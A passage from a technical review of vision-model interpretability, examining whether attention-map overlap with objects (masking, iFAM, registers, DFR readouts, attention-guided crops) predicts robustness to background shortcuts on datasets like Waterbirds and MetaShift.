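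The features of a convolutional network are only partly local, though. Once ConvNeXt-B was fine-tuned, late masking gained only 2 points over no masking, while early masking gained 11. In the small ConvNeXt, accuracy on the new backgrounds was 77.19% with the mask after the last stage, 81.22% with it after the second-to-last stage and 87.95% with it on the image. In the large one, moving the mask back one stage made almost no difference (79.39% and 79.68%), and only masking the image helped much (88.19%).

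The two models also differ in more than architecture. The ViT was trained with DINOv2 and took 518×518-pixel images as input, while ConvNeXt was trained on ImageNet and took 224×224-pixel images. Either difference could affect how local the features are.

### How much of the gap is leakage?

The ViT-B figures above have a more serious weakness. The readout received the CLS vector and the average of the patch vectors. CLS has no position in the image, so a mask of the bird has no entry for it, and Aniraj and colleagues don't explain what late masking did to it. If CLS still contained information from the water patches, the late-masked model had access to the background even if none of that information had leaked into the bird's patches.

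They also report results for a readout that uses the patch vectors alone, which avoids the problem:

| ViT-B, patch vectors only | No masking | Late masking | Early masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 24.71% | 71.63% | 66.37% |
| Fine-tuned | 67.74% | 84.50% | 89.22% |

Here late masking adds 17 points in the fine-tuned model, or 78% of what early masking adds, leaving a gap of under 5 points between the two. In the frozen model, late masking even beats early masking, which leakage can't explain. This is probably because the early-masked average includes vectors from all the blacked-out positions, while late masking sets everything outside the bird to zero. The frozen backbone may also handle black backgrounds poorly.

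So the effect of leakage on accuracy depends heavily on what the readout uses, and the headline result that late masking brings no gain overstates that effect. The fine-tuned patch-only result supports the causal reading, because forcing the readout to draw on the bird substantially raised accuracy on new backgrounds. It also suggests that the background would still have some influence even with a perfect attention map.

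### Blocking the background in every layer

Aniraj's group then built a model that learns its own mask and applies it before the features mix. They call it iFAM, for "inherently faithful attention maps", and describe it in Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. It uses two transformers, which they train together:

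1. The selector sees the whole image. It assigns each patch to one of $K$ object parts or to the background, using an earlier method of theirs called PDiscoFormer. The only labels are the image's class labels, but extra loss terms encourage the parts to be coherent regions that recur across images.
2. The assignments start out as soft weights. iFAM gives each patch entirely to its highest-weighted part and merges the object parts into one binary mask, with $s_i = 1$ for a selected patch and $s_i = 0$ for a discarded one.
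3. The predictor, a second transformer, classifies the image from the selected patches alone.

The third step works by changing the self-attention formula in every layer of the predictor:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}} + M\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $D$ is the length of the vectors. The new term, $M$, adds nothing to the score between two selected patches and adds $-\infty$ to any score that involves a discarded patch. The softmax exponentiates each score, so a score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of exactly zero. Suppose a patch on the bird has scores of 1 and 0 for two bird patches and 2 for a water patch. The ordinary weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the patch takes most of its input from the water. With the mask, the weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Because the mask applies in every layer, the water's pixels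 cannot reach the prediction, even indirectly.

A binary choice creates a problem for training. If a patch has a soft weight of 0.60, raising it to 0.61 leaves the patch selected and the loss unchanged, so the selector learns nothing from the predictor's mistakes. iFAM gets around this with a straight-through gradient, which one can write as

$$s = s_{\text{soft}} + \operatorname{sg}(s_{\text{hard}} - s_{\text{soft}})$$

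where $\operatorname{sg}$ tells the training procedure to treat a quantity as a constant. The value of $s$ is the hard 0 or 1, but its gradient is that of the soft weight. The predictor sees only selected patches, and the selector still finds out which soft weights to raise or lower.

On the usual two-class Waterbirds task, worst-group accuracies with a DINOv2 ViT-B were:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy |
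| --- | --- |
| Frozen backbone, no mask | 88.5% |
| Fine-tuned backbone, no mask | 95.8% |
| Late masking with the birds' true masks | 84.0% |
| Early masking with the birds' true masks | 97.2% |
| iFAM, with its own masks | 97.0% |

Leakage alone doesn't explain the 13-point gap between early and late masking with true masks, because the late-masked model also does worse than both models without any mask. Leakage could explain why a late mask fails to help, but not why it would do harm, so something else about that model must have lowered its accuracy. The table also shows that Waterbirds leaves little room for improvement with a strong backbone, since ordinary fine-tuning comes within 1.4 points of early masking.

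The ablations are more informative. They use four parts, and the test sets are the 200 species on Waterbirds backgrounds and a task called MetaShift, in which most of the training dogs are outdoors and most of the cats indoors, while all test images are indoors:

| Version of iFAM | 200 species, new backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Predictor's backbone frozen | 83.7% | 85.0% |
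| Soft masks | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Single part, no part-shaping losses | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| No second stage | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Dropping the second stage turns iFAM into a late-masking model and lowers its scores by 10 and 13 points. Some of that loss could come from removing a fine-tuned network, but the version with a frozen predictor still beats the single-stage one by 8 and 9.5 points, so early masking itself seems to help. Soft masks lower the scores by only 0.4 points on the birds and 2.3 on MetaShift, although Aniraj and colleagues argue that background tokens must be removed strictly.

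They state that late-masking models level off at about 76% on the 200 species, even with masks from a trained segmentation network. This holds only for the versions they compared. The fine-tuned patch-only model in their 2023 study reached 84.50% with late masks, about two points below iFAM.

### What a hard mask can't guarantee

iFAM's mask guarantees that the predictor sees only the selected patches. It doesn't guarantee that the prediction is independent of the background, because the selector looks at the whole image when it chooses them. With $o$ for the object and $b$ for the background, the prediction has the form

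$$f(o, b) = g\big(x_s, s\big), \qquad s = s(o, b)$$

where $x_s$ stands for the selected patches. The background can get in through $s$ in two ways. The selector might pick background patches, or it might encode the answer in the shape of the mask, for instance by including the bird's feet only when there is water. Earlier selector-predictor models had trouble of this kind, and the part-shaping losses exist largely to prevent it. The drop of 6 to 9.5 points without them suggests that they are needed.

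Attention masks don't always keep the background out. With eight parts on MetaShift, one part consistently covered indoor objects, which appear with cats in the training images. Removing that part by hand raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. On chest X-rays, where models can use drainage tubes as a clue to a collapsed lung, iFAM reached a worst-group AUC of 65.9%, compared with 48.1% for late masking. Removing a part that mostly covered the centre of the chest, where tubes often appear, raised the AUC to 67.3%.

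iFAM's masks also overlap the birds less than one might expect. On the new backgrounds, the mean IoU was 63.7% with four parts, 68.6% with eight and 70.2% with sixteen, while accuracy stayed between 86.1% and 86.2%. Within this range, a closer fit to the bird made no visible difference to accuracy, although changing the number of parts also changes the model in other ways.

### Leakage from one part to another

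Leakage can also happen within the object, when features at one part carry information about the rest. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, call this metonymy, after the figure of speech in which one thing stands for something connected with it, as "the crown" stands for a monarchy.

To measure this, they divided birds and faces into parts and extracted a feature vector for each part from a frozen backbone. They then trained a linear classifier on each part's features to predict attributes such as bill shape or wing colour. If features stay local, the head should predict the bill's shape much better than the wing does. They call the difference part specificity:

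$$\text{PS} = \text{precision using the right part} - \text{precision using the other parts}$$

Precision here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, and they averaged the difference over all parts. A low value doesn't prove leakage, since black heads and black wings may really occur together. They therefore repeated the measurement with early masking, which confines each feature vector to the pixels of its own part. This makes leakage impossible but preserves any correlation between the parts themselves.

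| Backbone | Birds: late | Birds: early | Faces: late | Faces: early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

On faces, early masking makes the features 4 to 15 times as specific. With late masking, the features at the wrong parts of a face predict an attribute nearly as well, on average, as those at the right part. The differences are smaller on birds, probably because the colours of a bird's parts really are correlated. Training that should make a backbone's features more local helps only a little. SAM does best on faces, at 0.094, still far below any early-masked value.

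These results are about parts of the object, so they don't measure how much of the background gets through. They are relevant to shortcuts on the object itself, such as using gender to recognise blond hair. A map that fell only on the hair would not show that the model ignored the chin, because the features at the hair can describe the whole face. Likewise, any CLS map that picks out a beak or a wing doesn't show that the model ignored the rest of the bird.

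Aniraj and colleagues also tested models on chest X-rays, measuring how often the part with the most confident prediction of a condition overlapped the region radiologists had marked. For RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, they overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. Among models trained to discover the parts themselves, a single-stage model reached 58%, and a two-stage model with hard masks and straight-through gradients reached 76%. Without those gradients, which let the selector learn from the predictor, hard masks reached only 56%, so isolating the parts wasn't enough by itself.

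### Information that never appears on the map

A further problem with large transformers is that CLS may barely use the patches that the map shows. The large DINOv2 models tend to store information about the whole image in a few patches with little content of their own, such as plain sky. These patches appear as bright spots in the attention map, far from the object. Later versions therefore include *registers*, extra vectors that correspond to no part of the image, where the model can store this information instead. Registers make the maps look much cleaner.

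However, Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, point out that CLS can read from the registers as well. With attention weights $a$ and value vectors $v$, what it takes in at the last layer is

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

and an attention map shows only the weights in the first sum.

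They measured how much each sum matters in four sizes of DINOv2. In the small and base models, CLS attended mostly to the patches. In the large and giant models it attended more to the registers, though this varied a lot between images in the giant one. They then zeroed the last layer's attention to either the registers or the patches and compared the output with the normal one. In the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same arrangement of images in feature space as the full output. In the giant model, the patches alone gave a very different arrangement, and the registers alone came closer to the full output's. In the two larger models, classifiers trained on the full output also did poorly when given only the patches' contribution.

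In one example from the giant model, the map was clean, but the patch contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output. A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Lappe and Giese note that not every image gives such an extreme result.

Registers could still matter despite an earlier finding that the strongest one looks nearly identical for every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. Lappe and Giese found that a few very large components dominate this comparison. The network scales these components down before the attention step, so the smaller ones, which can differ between images, can still influence CLS.

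This affects how to read an overlap score. On Waterbirds, Rammohan and colleagues found that CLS in the last layer of the giant model placed 55% of its attention on registers and 40% on patches. The model's mass of 0.61 is the share of patch attention that falls within the bird's box, so the box receives roughly a quarter of the total attention. The registers collected information from the patches in earlier layers, so what CLS takes from them may still be about the bird. Lappe and Giese's results show that the attention map is incomplete, but they didn't vary the backgrounds, so the results don't show that the missing information comes from the background.

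Removing the registers wouldn't solve this. Lappe and Giese report a very similar effect in large models without them, where the CLS token itself stores the information and its residual connection carries it into the output.

### One map, two readouts

A complete account of what the CLS token takes in would still leave out the readout. Two readouts on the same frozen backbone share the same attention map, so comparing them shows how much robustness can change while attention stays the same.

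Last-layer retraining provides such a comparison. The usual version, deep feature reweighting (DFR; Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), keeps the backbone fixed and fits a new linear readout to data in which every combination of class and background is equally common.

A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the features contain separate evidence from the bird and from the background, and the two are independent given the class. In the Waterbirds training set, a land background is 19 times as likely behind a landbird as behind a waterbird (95% against 5%). If a bird's own features favour "waterbird" by 5 to 1 and it stands on land, a readout fitted to these data arrives at odds of

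$$5 \times \frac{1}{19} \approx 0.26$$

and answers "landbird". In balanced data, land is equally common behind both kinds of bird, so the background contributes a factor of 1. The new readout keeps the odds of 5 to 1 and answers correctly. The features still contain the background, but the readout no longer gives it any weight.

Rammohan and colleagues tested an ordinary linear readout and DFR on frozen DINOv2 features. With ViT-S, the smallest model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.7% with the linear readout and 90.4% with DFR. The attention map was the same in both cases, with 82.0% of its mass in the bird's bounding box. Registers can't explain the difference either, because ViT-S attends mainly to patches.

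The comparison changes more than the balance of the groups. The ordinary readout learned from the biased training set, while DFR used the separate validation set. DFR also averaged 20 readouts and chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the 17.7 points comes from balancing alone. This doesn't weaken the conclusion about attention, because all of these changes leave the map unchanged.

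If "robust" means a worst-group accuracy of at least 85%, the result shows that the sufficiency and necessity readings can't both be true, at least for CLS maps, wherever the cut-off for high overlap is set. If a mass of 82% counts as high overlap, the model with the ordinary readout has high overlap but isn't robust, so high overlap isn't sufficient. If 82% doesn't count as high, the DFR model is robust without high overlap, so high overlap isn't necessary. The result is compatible with the causal reading, because robustness can have more than one cause, and with the claim that overlap predicts robustness on average across backbones.

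In the masking study, Aniraj and colleagues made a similar comparison that needs no information about groups. They trained a readout for the frozen ViT-B on images with the background removed, then tested it on complete images. Accuracy on the new backgrounds was 82.15%, compared with 76.65% for a readout trained on complete images. (They give this baseline as 76.55% in the results above and 76.65% elsewhere.) For ConvNeXt-B the gain was only about one point.

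Changing the readout has its limits, however, and a second dataset shows them. In the version of MetaShift that Rammohan and colleagues used, every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors, and the test images reverse this. Worst-group accuracies were:

| DINOv2 backbone | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: DFR | Cats and dogs: ordinary | Cats and dogs: DFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
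| ViT-S | 72.7% | 90.4% | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| ViT-B | 84.0% | 94.0% | 68.2% | 65.9% |
| ViT-L | 89.3% | 97.1% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| ViT-G | 92.8% | 96.4% | 76.8% | 74.2% |

DFR helps every backbone on Waterbirds and none on cats and dogs. The cats and dogs dataset has no separate validation set, so DFR had to retrain on part of the training images, which include no outdoor cats or indoor dogs to balance against the rest. A readout can learn to disregard the background only if some of its training images show a class against a background that usually goes with another class. If there are no such images, one of the few options left is to keep the background out of the features, which early masking does without needing them.

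## Are models that attend to objects more robust?

Attention maps could help predict which models will perform well on images with new backgrounds, even if the maps leave out part of what a model uses. Testing this requires a varied set of models, with an overlap score and a robustness score for each.

### Similar maps, different sensitivity

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this kind in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with the object outlined in every image. They then froze a range of pretrained ResNets and vision transformers and fitted a linear readout to each. All the models classified over 90% of the test images correctly.

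To find out which pixels each model relied on, they added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths. Write $a_{fg}$ for the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ for the accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar{a}$ for the mean of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2 \min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.8 with noise on the background and 0.5 with noise on the object. The mean is 0.65, the smaller of 0.65 and 0.35 is 0.35, and

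$$\text{RFS} = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{2 \times 0.35} \approx 0.43$$

The denominator, 0.70, is the largest gap possible for a model with that mean, since accuracies of 1.0 and 0.3 also average 0.65. Dividing by it makes models comparable even when noise affects them to very different degrees. A model with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.94 has a gap of 0.04, which is half the 0.08 its mean allows, so its RFS is 0.5. A positive score means that noise on the object does more harm than noise on the background.

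RFS varied widely between models. ResNets with adversarial training (training on images altered to cause errors) had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet, had the next lowest. The RFS of transformers rose as the noise got stronger, while that of ResNets stayed fairly stable. The results were nearly the same when Moayeri and colleagues fixed the total amount of noise in each region, so object size alone doesn't explain them.

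The attribution maps did not show these differences. Moayeri and colleagues kept the parts of each Grad-CAM map above half its maximum and measured their intersection over union (IoU) with the object's outline. On average, IoU was similar across models. Four other overlap scores didn't rank the models consistently. They also noted that the adversarially trained ResNets had high alignment despite having the lowest RFS.

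This counts against using Grad-CAM overlap to predict how much a model depends on the object. It is weaker evidence about generalisation, because RFS doesn't measure accuracy on new backgrounds. Noise in the background might also disrupt a model's processing of the whole image, even if the model doesn't use the background's content.

### Larger models attend less to the object

Rammohan and colleagues measured CLS attention directly, in six families of vision transformer. In all five self-supervised families, the largest model put less of its last-layer attention on the object than the smallest did. These are the masses inside the birds' boxes on Waterbirds:

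| Family | Smallest model | Mass | Largest model | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO (original) | ViT-S, 21 million parameters | 68.9% | ViT-B, 86 million | 64.9% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-S, 21 million | 82.0% | ViT-G, 1.1 billion | 60.8% |
| DINOv3 | ViT-S, 21 million | 76.7% | ViT-7B, 6.7 billion | 57.7% |
| iBOT | ViT-S, 21 million | 69.6% | ViT-L, 307 million | 55.7% |
| MAE | ViT-B, 86 million | 47.4% | ViT-H, 632 million | 37.7% |
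| OpenCLIP | ViT-B, 86 million | 48.0% | ViT-g, 1.0 billion | 52.2% |

A small model doesn't always have a good fit. DeiT-S, which learned from labels, has the same size, patch size and training images as the smallest DINO model, but its mass is only 39.4%, compared with 68.9% for the DINO model. Using 8×8 patches instead of 16×16 raises the DINO model's mass to 75.7%.

The larger DINOv2 models have less overlap but are much more robust, so greater overlap does not predict greater robustness. The table below gives each model's mass and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with an ordinary linear readout on the full image. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the model only chose where to crop the image and ViT-G did everything else.

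| DINOv2 model | Mass | Worst group, full image | Worst group, as crop selector for ViT-G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 82.0% | 72.7% | 94.4% |
| ViT-B | 76.4% | 84.0% | 93.5% |
| ViT-L | 65.0% | 89.3% | 86.0% |
| ViT-G | 60.8% | 92.8% | 89.9% |

On full images, models with more mass on the bird tend to have lower worst-group accuracy (the correlation is about −0.95), but this is based on only four models from one family. Comparing different families can reverse the relationship. For example, the OpenCLIP ViT-L has less mass on the bird than the DINOv2 ViT-L (56.1% against 65.0%) and is also much less robust (69.2% against 89.3%).

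### Choosing where to look

The crop experiment explains how larger models can be more robust despite their poorer attention. Rammohan and colleagues split the work between a selector, which decides where to look, and an embedding model, which turns what is there into features:

1. The selector processes the whole image and gives a last-layer CLS attention map.
2. A crop goes where a 64×64 square, in an image of 224×224 pixels, captures the most attention. The standard version adds a 32×32 crop that doesn't overlap the other one. Together they cover about 10% of the image.
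3. The embedding model processes each crop separately, after enlargement to 224×224.
4. A logistic regression, trained on the joined features of the crops, gives the label.

This is a form of early masking and, as with iFAM's masks, the background can still influence which region the selector picks.

With two DINOv2 models in the two roles and a single crop, the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

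| Selector | ViT-S as embedding model | ViT-G as embedding model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 80.4% | 94.4% |
| ViT-G | 71.7% | 89.9% |

When ViT-S selects the crops, switching the embedding model from ViT-S to ViT-G gains 14.0 points. Then switching the selector to ViT-G as well loses 4.5 points, so using ViT-G for both roles is 9.5 points better than using ViT-S for both. The larger model has poorer attention and selects worse crops, but it more than makes up for this by extracting much better features from any given crop.

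These results support a version of the causal reading, since only the location of the crop changes, not the features or the type of readout. Across five datasets and four embedding models, ViT-S was the best selector in 18 of 20 cases. But the experiment varies the crop rather than the embedding model's own attention, so a penalty that changed a large model's attention map might not have the same effect.

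Overlap also doesn't fully explain which selectors work best. ViT-L has slightly more mass on the bird than ViT-G, yet its Waterbirds crops gave lower accuracy with all four embedding models.

The link between mass and worst-group accuracy is weaker still when selectors come from different families. In another experiment, OpenCLIP's ViT-L labelled a single 128×128 crop by comparing it with phrases, without any training on Waterbirds. Across the eight selectors Rammohan and colleagues tried, four from DINOv2 and four from OpenCLIP, the correlation is about 0.53, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few selectors.

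### How much the crops gain

The choice of crop makes a large difference, but this doesn't mean that cropping is much better than using the full image. With ViT-G as the embedding model throughout, the results were:

| Test and measure | Full image | Crops chosen by ViT-S | Crops chosen by ViT-G | Central crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spawrious O2O, accuracy | 87.8% | 89.2% | 83.1% | 72.6% |
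| Spawrious M2M, accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 80.6% | 61.4% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 92.8% | 94.4% | 89.9% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift cats and dogs, worst group | 76.8% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| MetaShift Animals, worst class | 75.9% | 70.8% | 69.2% | 72.4% |

(O2O and M2M are two versions of Spawrious. MetaShift Animals has eight classes, and its training and test images show each class in different contexts.)

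On Waterbirds, attention-guided cropping gains only 1.6 points, or 2.5 with the extra smaller crop. A fixed crop from the middle of the image does about as well without using attention, because the birds tend to be near the centre. When Rammohan and colleagues centred the 64×64 crop on the bird's true box, worst-group accuracy was 93.8%, one point above the full image and slightly below the ViT-S crops. So knowing where the bird is adds little once the features are this good. The crop centred on the true box isn't quite a test of perfect masking, though, because a small square can cut off part of a large bird or include water beside a small one.

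On MetaShift Animals, the full image scores 5.1 points higher than the ViT-S crops, possibly because the crops leave out too much of the animal or of its useful surroundings. In a test with ViT-S in both roles, going from one 64×64 crop to four, which shows more of the image, raised worst-class accuracy on MetaShift Animals from 61.8% to 68.3% but lowered it on Spawrious O2O from 91.5% to 86.0%.

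Enlargement also contributes to the gains, as it did for the object crops in earlier studies. When Rammohan and colleagues enlarged the whole image to 518×518 pixels without removing anything, ViT-S's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.7% to 81.6%, slightly above the 80.4% it achieved with its own crop. On cats and dogs, however, enlargement reached only 60.9%, against 68.3% with crops, and crops also did better on both versions of Spawrious. Excluding the background therefore seems to matter more on those datasets.

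Retraining the readout alone failed on cats and dogs, but adding crops raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-S from 54.5% to 67.7%. On Waterbirds, where retraining already worked well, the crops added only 0.6 points.

Cropping to the attended region can reduce accuracy when the relevant feature is a small part of the object. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, ViT-S attends to the face or lower body. Cropping to these regions gave a worst-group accuracy of 23.3%, compared with 31.1% for the full image. Rammohan and colleagues then trained a network of about 3,000 parameters to shift the attention map towards the hair, which raised worst-group accuracy to 66.1%.

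### The last layer may be the wrong one

Overlap between attention and the object falls with model size partly because it is conventionally measured at the last layer. In the DINOv2 models with registers, ViT-S and ViT-B put the most attention on the object in their last layer, but ViT-L peaks at layer 21 of 24 and ViT-G at layer 32 of 40. On Waterbirds, the share of attention on the object falls by 12–13 points between the peak and the last layer in both larger models.

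In ViT-G, the share of attention going to registers rises from 41% to 55% over the same layers. This doesn't mean that registers cause the decline, because without them the gap in last-layer mass between ViT-S and ViT-G is wider, at 37 points instead of 21.

Rammohan and colleagues used this pattern to raise overlap without changing the selector. For each model, they found the layer with the most mass on the objects in ImageNet's validation images and used it to choose crops on the other datasets. When that layer wasn't the last one, using it instead of the last layer improved worst-group or worst-class accuracy in 40 of 60 cases and lowered it in 19.

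Some changes were large. With the largest MAE model as selector, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 23.5 points, though only to 39.6%. With the middle-sized MAE model, it rose by 15.3 points on Waterbirds but fell by 8.1 on Spawrious O2O. The 60 cases are far from independent because they share models and datasets. They are still evidence that higher overlap tends to produce better crops, and the selector's size can't explain this result.

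Most of the disadvantage of large selectors also disappears when they use their best layer. The smallest model in each family, using its last layer, still beat the largest model at its best layer in 16 of 25 comparisons, but for DINOv2 on Waterbirds the scores were close, at 95.3% for the smallest and 95.0% for the largest. A study that ranks backbones by last-layer overlap could therefore give large models a low score because of their final few layers, even if their earlier layers locate objects well.

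### Birds away from the centre

On Waterbirds, iFAM, which learns its masks during training, reaches 96.1% with eight parts, slightly more than the 95.3% of the attention-guided crops. Rammohan and colleagues suspect that iFAM benefits from the birds' central position. To check, they sorted the test images by the bird's distance from the centre:

| Test images | Number | iFAM, worst group | Crops, worst group |
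| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most central 1% | 58 | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Least central 1% | 58 | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Most central 10% | 580 | 96.6% | 78.0% |
| Least central 10% | 580 | 92.3% | 84.6% |

Rammohan and colleagues emphasise the 1% subsets, in which iFAM loses 18.2 points and the crops lose 10.6. But the 58 images are split into four groups, and 81.8% and 72.7% correspond to nine and eight birds out of eleven. If the worst groups are that small, one bird accounts for about nine points, so the difference between the two declines could come from a single image. The paper notes that the smallest groups have fewer than 20 images.

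The 10% subsets are better evidence. iFAM still loses 4.3 points away from the centre, while the crops gain 6.6, which fits the suspicion that iFAM relies partly on position. But iFAM has the higher worst-group accuracy in every subset. The comparison is also uneven, because the crops used ViT-S in both roles here, while iFAM used the larger ViT-B.

Model size also matters on MetaShift Animals. Rammohan and colleagues report that the crops beat the better version of iFAM by two points in worst-class accuracy (70.8% against 68.8%), but those crops use ViT-G as the embedding model. With ViT-B, the size that iFAM uses, the crops reach 68.2% and the advantage disappears. On cats and dogs, the crops stay ahead even with ViT-B, at 76.2% against 73.5%. It is therefore too early to conclude that pretrained attention generalises better than attention trained for the task.

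### Accuracy on familiar images as a confound

The DINOv2 results show how a third factor can hide a benefit of attending to the object. A third factor could also make overlap look useful when it isn't. The obvious candidate is accuracy on familiar images, because models that are more accurate on familiar images tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones too. This pattern is often called "accuracy on the line" because models fall near a line when one accuracy is plotted against the other.

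Effective robustness corrects for this. It is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy one would expect from its performance on familiar data:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the trend fitted over many models. Suppose that models with 80% accuracy on familiar images usually get 60% on new backgrounds, and that models with 90% usually get 70%. Three models might compare like this:

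| Model | Overlap | Familiar images | New backgrounds | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 90% | 70% | 0 points |
| B | 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 0 points |
| C | 0.5 | 80% | 65% | +5 points |

Model A's attention map overlaps most with the object, and the model has the highest accuracy on new backgrounds, but that accuracy is no higher than its accuracy on familiar images would suggest. Only Model C does better on new backgrounds than expected on this basis, and its map overlaps no more with the object than Model B's. To be useful for choosing a model, overlap should predict something that ordinary test accuracy doesn't.

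*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 326 ImageNet classifiers. Its "object focus" score is based on how much accuracy drops when backgrounds from other classes replace the original ones, rather than on attention overlap, so it measures dependence on the background more directly. Its OOD robustness score is accuracy on five shifted datasets divided by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images.

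Across the 326 models, object focus correlated strongly with OOD robustness, but also with ordinary accuracy and nearly every other measure, as one would expect if some models are better all round. Dividing OOD accuracy by ordinary accuracy doesn't remove this confound. In the example above, A's ratio is 70/90, or 0.78, and B's is 60/80, or 0.75, although their effective robustness is the same.

Comparisons between groups of models help to separate the two properties. In each row, Hesse and colleagues compared supervised models with counterparts built on the same kinds of backbone:

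| Counterpart of the supervised models | Pairs | Accuracy | Object focus | OOD robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-supervised, only the readout trained on labels | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Self-supervised, then fine-tuned throughout | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Vision-language | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

The frozen self-supervised models are the most relevant, because self-supervised transformers are known for attention maps that fit objects closely. With only a new readout trained, these models depended on the background more than the supervised ones did. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that attention maps may not be reliable explanations. The evidence is indirect because there are no overlap scores for the same models, and the self-supervised models were also less accurate overall.

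The vision-language models were far more robust than their counterparts, although average object focus was the same. This is evidence against the claim that robustness in general requires less dependence on the background, but it is weaker evidence about robustness to new backgrounds, because the five shifted datasets mainly change how the object looks. They contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylised images and other renditions. Vision-language models have also seen many images of these kinds in training.

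### Overlap and robot control

*What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (Burns, Witzel and colleagues, 2023) tests overlap more directly, using simulated robot arms. The researchers froze each of 15 pretrained vision models and trained a small network on its features to imitate expert demonstrations of ten tasks, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. They then changed the lighting or the textures, or added distracting objects, and measured how often the robot still succeeded.

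For the vision transformers among the 15, they also computed the IoU between objects and the last-layer CLS attention, averaged over heads. This IoU correlated strongly and positively with success under the changed conditions. Transformers with higher IoU also kept the highest success rates as the number of distracting objects rose from one to nine. Of the changes tested, adding distracting objects is the most like an unfamiliar background.

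The transformers' general quality doesn't seem to explain this result, since their accuracy on ImageNet predicted success poorly. Success under familiar conditions was a better predictor, but with notable exceptions. One transformer pretrained for robot control fell from a success rate of 39.9% to 6.6% when conditions changed. However, Burns and colleagues related each measure to success separately, so it is unclear how much adding overlap would improve a prediction that already used success under familiar conditions.

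They also tested two of the transformers on a real robot that had to pick up a screwdriver, after changing the lighting and the screwdriver's position from those used in training. MoCo-v3, a self-supervised model with high overlap, succeeded in four of ten attempts. MVP, a model designed for control, failed all ten and usually didn't locate the screwdriver. Two models with ten attempts each are weak evidence for a correlation, but MVP's trouble locating the screwdriver fits the explanation that good localisation helps.

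This is evidence for the prediction reading, but it may not carry over to classification. A robot has to locate a screwdriver to grasp it, so features that separate objects from their surroundings are useful for the task, whereas a classifier only has to name the object. Burns and colleagues suggest that manipulation may differ from the usual vision tasks, because measures that predict robustness in image classification did not predict it for their transformers.

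Some tasks need more than finding the objects. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (Puebla and Bowers, 2024) tested six models that use attention to separate the objects in a scene, along with an ordinary ResNet-50. The tasks were about sameness. In the simplest, the model had to find which of two shapes matched a third. In the hardest, it had to find which of two pairs showed the same relation, "same" or "different", as a third pair. The models learned from one set of shapes and were then tested on 13 sets that looked different but followed the same rules.

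The object-centric models could separate the objects even in many of the unfamiliar images, and they learned and generalised better than the ResNet-50 on the simpler tasks. They still struggled on the harder tasks. Finding the objects was not enough to generalise in these tests, because the models also had to learn a relation between the objects. The images were synthetic shapes without a misleading scene behind them, so the result has little bearing on whether object-centric models avoid using the background as a shortcut.

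## Tests that change the background

Researchers can test directly whether a classifier relies on the background by changing the background and checking whether the classifier's answers change. They remove the background, replace it, or collect photographs in which it differs naturally. These tests measure accuracy, not attention. Their results are compared with an overlap score, so a flaw in the test can create or hide a link between accuracy and overlap.

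### Context removed

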